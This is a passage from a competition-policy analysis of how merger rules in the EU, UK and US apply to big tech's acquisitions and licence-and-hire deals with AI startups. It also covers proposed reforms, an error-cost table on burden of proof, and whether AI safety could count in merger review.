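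China can review deals below its merger thresholds, and its response to Meta's acquisition of Manus shows that it will also try to block or undo a sale after a startup has moved abroad. Its power to enforce such an order depends on whether the founders, staff or buyer still have interests in China. Even if the companies comply, Meta's engineers may already have learned much of what made Manus worth buying.

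## What reforms of merger review have been proposed, and would they help?

The biggest recent reform is the European Commission's new merger guidelines, announced on 7 December 2026. They give officials more ways to argue that buying a startup harms innovation, but they don't widen the range of deals the Commission can review, so they would not have let it continue its case over Microsoft and Inflection. Most proposals to widen that range, or to make dominant buyers prove that a purchase is harmless, are still only ideas. Whether such rules would do more good than harm depends largely on how many startup deals are harmful, and nobody has measured that for AI.

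### Finding out about deals

In a February 2026 letter that Torys quotes, several US senators told the FTC and the Justice Department that licence-and-hire deals "function as de facto mergers". The letter puts pressure on the agencies but creates no duty to report anything. The guidance that the FTC's chair mentioned does not seem to have been published, but it could list the facts that make a deal look like an acquisition, such as the share of staff hired and the size of any payment to investors. Buyers' lawyers would probably take the guidance seriously, though courts would not have to follow it.

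A formal rule would be stronger. In 2013 the FTC adopted one that treats certain exclusive licences for drug patents as asset purchases that companies must report, and an appeals court upheld it. The FTC could try a similar rule for non-exclusive licences when the buyer also hires most of the startup's staff. Such a rule would have covered the Groq and Inflection deals.

The FTC would have to expect a lawsuit, though, and it recently lost one. In February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down its expanded merger notification form, which took companies an average of 105 hours to complete, up from 37, according to ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026). The FTC has since asked for comments on other ways to collect more information. A longer form would not reveal licence-and-hire deals anyway, because only companies that already have to report a deal fill it in.

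Germany and Austria have merger review thresholds based on a deal's price, €400 million and €200 million respectively. The reasoning is that if a buyer will pay that much for a company with few sales, the company must matter for some other reason. Microsoft's deal with Inflection exceeded both thresholds, and Nvidia's with Groq exceeded them many times over. Amazon's $400 million deal with Covariant exceeded only the Austrian one. But both countries also require the startup to be significantly active there, which is why Germany could not review the Inflection deal. Counting research staff as well as users towards that requirement would help bring young AI companies under review, although many have neither in a given country.

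Price thresholds also miss small companies that matter for safety. Before OpenAI bought Promptfoo, the company was last valued at $119 million, below the German, Austrian and US thresholds.

Another approach is to make particular buyers report more of their deals. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, companies the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, must tell it about planned mergers of any size involving digital services. The Commission considered the Inflection deal a merger, so by its own reasoning this duty should cover similar deals by gatekeepers. The duty did not apply to Nvidia's deal with Groq, because Nvidia was not a gatekeeper at the time. Even when a deal is reported, the Commission needs a separate legal basis to review it.

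The UK has a similar duty for companies with "strategic market status", such as Google and Apple, which must report certain deals worth at least £25 million before completing them. That threshold is low enough to reveal many small purchases, but the duty applies only if the buyer acquires enough shares or votes, so it would miss most licence-and-hire deals.

### Europe's options after Illumina

Torys reports that the Commission is encouraging national authorities to refer acqui-hires that fall below the usual thresholds. Since the Illumina ruling, only countries that can review a deal themselves can refer it, so more countries would need to adopt call-in powers. Adopting them requires no change to EU law, but companies would face rules that differ from country to country, and Nvidia's court challenge over Run:ai could still weaken such referrals.

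The EU could instead give the Commission its own price threshold or call-in power. The Commission could then have reviewed the Inflection deal, and perhaps the Groq deal too, without a request from a member state. But the EU Merger Regulation rests partly on a treaty article that requires unanimity, so a single government could block the change. The Commission can revise its guidelines alone, which may be one reason it has done that first.

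### The new EU guidelines

The EU's new merger guidelines replace versions from 2004 and 2008 and apply to deals that companies notify from 1 January 2027. According to EUbusiness's *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), they cover killer acquisitions for the first time and create an "innovation shield" for harmless deals involving startups. The details below come from the April draft of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026).

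The draft covers buyers that end either a startup's project or their own. It warns that a buyer may have more reason to stop an early-stage project, because it can still avoid most of the development cost. This fits the earlier example, in which the incumbent shelved the startup's product only if finishing it was expensive.

Officials could also object to a merger of two research organisations before either has a product. They would look at the size and experience of the research teams, and at how many similar organisations remain. This suits AI better than a test based on sales. In the Inflection case, officials would have focused on the team instead of Pi's small audience. They might still have cleared the deal, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all had strong teams. The case against Nvidia and Groq would be stronger, since Nvidia has fewer serious rivals in AI chips.

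The draft also gives buyers an argument for approval, because it lists mergers that speed up "access to scarce talent" among those that may help innovation. Almost any buyer of an AI startup could say that about its deal. But the draft also discusses harm to competition for workers, which *Reflections on the European Commission's draft Merger Guidelines* (Zoido and Avagliano, 2026) describes as a new addition. An official who thought a deal would hold down engineers' pay could therefore raise that concern directly.

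The innovation shield protects a purchase from every theory of harm if the purchase meets certain conditions. If a startup's research project would compete with the buyer's existing product, the shield normally applies when the two companies have no more than 40% of the market and at least three other firms have independent projects with similar potential. A buyer that fails this test can still use the shield to buy a startup, unless it is a gatekeeper or the largest firm in the market. The buyer's share of closely related markets is also limited to 40%, with the same exception for startup purchases.

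Nvidia could not use the shield to buy a rival chip designer, because Nvidia is the largest firm in that market. Google probably could not use it to buy a chatbot developer, because Google has far more than 40% of the closely related search market. But Amazon might have been able to use it to buy Adept, because Amazon's share of cloud computing is about 30% and plenty of other companies were developing models.

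Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's Draft Merger Guidelines and the "Innovation Shield"* expects that the shield will mostly help smaller companies grow, and that officials will judge the largest platforms' deals by whether they entrench the platforms' dominance. That seems right for a platform buying close to a market it dominates. To test for entrenchment under the draft, officials would check whether a dominant company is gaining control of something rivals need, such as data, infrastructure or an important route to customers. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face fits this description well. But Hugging Face's revenue is too low for an automatic EU review, so a member state would have to refer the deal before the Commission could apply the test.

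### Why the 2023 US guidelines have had little visible effect

The US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines contain similar ideas and also cover a series of small purchases. The Trump administration has kept them. But ACT, a trade group for small software companies that has received much of its funding from Apple, says the agencies' leaders have signalled little interest in following them closely.

*The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder, 2026) examined 41 deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft began between January 2024 and June 2026. The agencies did not sue under section 7 of the Clayton Act to block any of them. Snyder argues that many of these deals fitted the guidelines' new theories. Alphabet alone made eight AI-related deals, which the agencies could have challenged together as a series.

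Snyder's main explanation is a mismatch between the theories and the evidence. In economic models, a platform's purchase of a startup can reduce competition under certain conditions. It may take years to learn whether those conditions hold, but the agencies normally have to go to court before the deal closes. Snyder contrasts this with monopoly cases, in which a court can look at what a company has already done. In the Google search case, for example, the government could show the judge contracts and their measured effect on rival search engines.

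The contrast is weaker than it looks. Of the four monopoly cases that Snyder cites, the government filed three before it issued the guidelines, so they say little about how willing the agencies were to sue afterwards. The 41 deals also span two administrations with different priorities. And if the guidelines persuaded some companies to drop a purchase or turn it into a licence, a count of lawsuits would not show it. (Snyder does consider three other explanations.)

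Still, the FTC's failure to stop Meta from buying Within shows that the evidence problem is real. Snyder concludes that monopoly cases should be the main way to apply these theories to technology companies. Such cases would often come too late for AI, as the FTC's loss over Instagram and WhatsApp suggests.

### Making the buyer prove its case

One reform would make the buyer prove that a deal is harmless, since the agencies may be unable to prove what the startup would have become. The law professors Mark Lemley and Matthew Wansley propose this for a few named companies that want to buy startups with potentially disruptive technology. As Kazimirov explains, the buyer could win only by showing that the startup was going to fail and that nobody else could rescue it. Adept might have met the first condition, but Groq would have struggled to, given how highly investors had valued it a few months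 earlier.

Congress has considered a similar rule. The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act of 2021 would have required the largest online platforms to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that a purchase did not harm competition in specified ways. A House committee approved it, but it expired in January 2023 without a vote in either chamber. The bill covered purchases of shares and assets, so it would have been unclear, as it is under present law, whether licence-and-hire deals were included.

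A less drastic change would let an authority consider how large a harm would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a startup has a one-in-five chance of becoming a rival worth $10 billion to customers, and selling it to the dominant company would certainly save them $500 million. On average, the sale would cost customers $2 billion and save them $500 million, so they would be better off if it were blocked. A "more likely than not" test would allow the sale because the chance of harm is only 20%. A panel led by the economist Jason Furman recommended weighing both factors to the UK government in 2019, but the government did not adopt the proposal. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate the probability, and the two sides' experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

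The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp proposes letting large platforms take only a non-exclusive licence to a startup's technology, so that others could use it too. But the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals already used non-exclusive licences, and Kazimirov thinks such licences do very little to protect competition once the engineers have left.

Kazimirov's own remedies are meant to leave engineers free to change jobs. An agency could treat the engineers as the assets in a sale, or ask a court to treat the deal as a merger regardless of its form. It could also require a company to give up, for each developer it absorbs, a proportionate amount of control over other AI developers it works with. The agency would set out these terms in a "de-staking notice". If the company refused, the agency would challenge its partnership agreements with those developers, including exclusive rights,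 commitments to buy cloud services and any say in how the developers are run.

After the Inflection deal, for instance, Microsoft would have had to reduce its influence over OpenAI. That might have done more for competition than reviving Inflection, since OpenAI was much stronger. But an agency would still need legal grounds to challenge the agreements, and a cloud company facing such a rule might invest less in AI laboratories. The remedy also suits the Groq deal poorly, because Nvidia could give up its stake in Reflection AI, which makes models, and customers would still have one fewer independent supplier of chips.

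Kazimirov also suggests a non-binding agreement in which founders promise staff not to leave for a large company unless everyone leaves together or those staying behind have a workable long-term plan. This could have helped the 200 or so people left at Windsurf. The agreement would not help competition if the whole team moved.

### How many harmless deals would a stricter rule stop?

A stricter merger rule lets fewer harmful deals through but stops more harmless ones. Economists call the damage from both kinds of mistake error costs. Suppose big tech companies want to buy 1,000 startups. If the authority has to prove harm, it stops 20% of the harmful deals and 2% of the harmless ones. If the buyer has to prove that a deal is harmless, the figures rise to 80% and 10%. A ban stops every deal. These rates are illustrative.

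| Share of deals that are harmful | Rule | Harmful deals stopped | Harmless deals stopped | Harmless deals stopped per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Authority must prove harm | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 5% | Buyer must prove no harm | 40 | 95 | 2.4 |
| 5% | Ban | 50 | 950 | 19 |
| 40% | Authority must prove harm | 80 | 12 | 0.15 |
| 40% | Buyer must prove no harm | 320 | 60 | 0.19 |
| 40% | Ban | 400 | 600 | 1.5 |

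If 5% of deals are harmful, moving the burden of proof to the buyer stops an additional 30 harmful deals and 76 harmless ones, so the change is worthwhile only if a harmful deal does at least 2.5 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. If 40% are harmful, it stops an additional 240 harmful deals and 48 harmless ones, so the change is worthwhile even if a harmful deal does only a fifth as much damage as blocking a harmless one.

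Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions in the drug industry are killer acquisitions, which is the closest available measure of the share of deals that are harmful. The share of harmful deals could be higher, because a purchase can reduce competition without ending a product. The European Commission has approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed in the past ten years, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026), but this doesn't show how many were harmless, because an authority has to approve harmful deals when it can't prove the harm.

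Choosing the right deals to examine matters more than the overall share of harmful deals. In the drug study, killer acquisitions were about 23% of deals between companies with overlapping products. With the rates in the table, a rule that makes the buyer prove its case stops about 2.2 harmless deals for every harmful one if it covers all drug deals, and 0.4 if it covers only the overlapping ones. A rule for AI could apply only when a dominant company buys a startup working on something close to its main product. Such a rule would cover the Groq deal but not most acqui-hires.

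### Would founders and engineers lose out?

Investors in startups cash out through acquisitions more than 90% of the time, according to ACT, so a rule that delays or blocks acquisitions affects almost every founder's plans. Significant US merger investigations took an average of 12.3 months in 2025, up from 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016. In December 2025 the data company Verisk abandoned its purchase of AccuLynx, a software firm, because the FTC had not finished its review by the deadline in the companies' contract. A year's wait could ruin an AI startup that has to pay for computing power every month.

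Those averages cover only in-depth investigations, which most deals never face. Reviews can also be quick. According to ACT, the European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai in about two months. A firm deadline for startup deals would answer much of this objection without weakening the legal test.

Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, whose work Caminade and colleagues discuss, warn that if regulators treat licence-and-hire deals as strictly as ordinary purchases, founders lose another way to exit and investors may put less money into new companies. This is a good reason not to block licence-and-hire deals while review of ordinary purchases remains slow. If authorities cleared harmless purchases quickly and reviewed both kinds of deal in the same way, fewer founders would have a reason to choose a licence-and-hire deal that leaves half their staff behind.

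Engineers' freedom to change jobs is a more basic limit. As Kazimirov says, a court should not order people to stay with an employer. But a rule could allow job offers and still make the buyer wait to pay the startup or its investors. Without that payment, the startup would have a reason to bid to keep its staff, as in Bar-Isaac and colleagues' model. However, the engineers might still leave during a long review, and the startup would end up with neither a team nor the money.

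### Could merger review take safety into account?

Kazimirov's remedies do not mention AI safety. The European Commission's draft lists quality, privacy, sustainability and resilience among the things companies compete on besides price, but does not list AI safety. What follows is therefore about how far existing law could extend to AI safety, not about a reform that either has proposed.

The easiest way to consider safety in merger review is to treat it as part of product quality, because this would need no new law. A competition authority might find that two developers were competing to make their AI agents more reliable, and that the merged company could cut its testing without losing customers. This approach would do little about dangers to people who are not customers.

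Merging companies could also use safety as a defence. Two frontier developers might argue that a merger would end a dangerous race between them. Under the draft, they would have to show that this benefit was verifiable, depended on the merger, and would reach the customers the merger would otherwise harm. Customers would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, as everyone would, but it is very hard to verify that a merger would prevent one. The companies would also have to explain why they couldn't agree to slow down without merging. If antitrust law prevented such an agreement, their case for merging would be stronger.

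A competition authority could also approve a deal on conditions. It might require the buyer to keep a safety team independent, give that team a fixed share of computing power, or keep a testing tool open to rivals. DeepMind's founders negotiated something like this privately, but no outsider could enforce it, whereas a competition authority can fine a company that breaks its promises. When Google bought Fitbit, it promised the European Commission that for ten years it would not use Europeans' health data for advertising, and a trustee monitors this.

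However, an authority can normally impose conditions only to fix a competition problem, so it would first have to find one. It would also need to know whether a safety team was independent in practice. A buyer could keep the team's budget intact but ignore its advice, or the best researchers could leave. A government AI safety institute would be better able to notice these problems than competition lawyers.

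The most ambitious option is a separate public-interest test, which several countries already have for the news media. In the EU, national authorities reviewing media plurality consider whether enough different people will control the media after a merger, which competition law does not cover. A government could similarly consider whether enough independent frontier AI developers would remain after a merger, and whether they would use different safety methods. UK ministers can already intervene in mergers to protect media plurality or financial stability, and they can add new grounds with Parliament's approval.

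EU countries have less freedom when the Commission is reviewing a merger. They can act on grounds of public security if there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat", but they have to prove the threat and choose the mildest measure that works. According to the European Commission's draft, a condition is easier to justify than a ban. Governments have more room to act against buyers from outside the EU, which in AI would usually mean American companies.

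ICLE, a US law and economics research centre, wants the Commission to keep aims such as resilience, democracy and security out of its assessment where they fall outside its legal mandate. Including AI safety would be even more worrying, because the term is vague enough to justify almost any decision. A minister could use it as an excuse to protect a national champion, punish an unpopular company or approve a bad merger. In 2008 the UK government let Lloyds buy its rival HBOS to protect financial stability, despite the competition authority's concerns, and within months taxpayers owned a large part of the combined bank.

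A general safety test would also require officials to know whether having fewer developers makes AI safer, and the race models and the case for variety lead to opposite conclusions. Officials could more easily judge whether a particular deal would end independent testing or a safety method that nobody else is working on. For Promptfoo, an official could have checked how many neutral alternatives customers had, and would probably have approved the sale. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, the deal would have deserved a closer look because Goodfire's tools would have been harder to replace.
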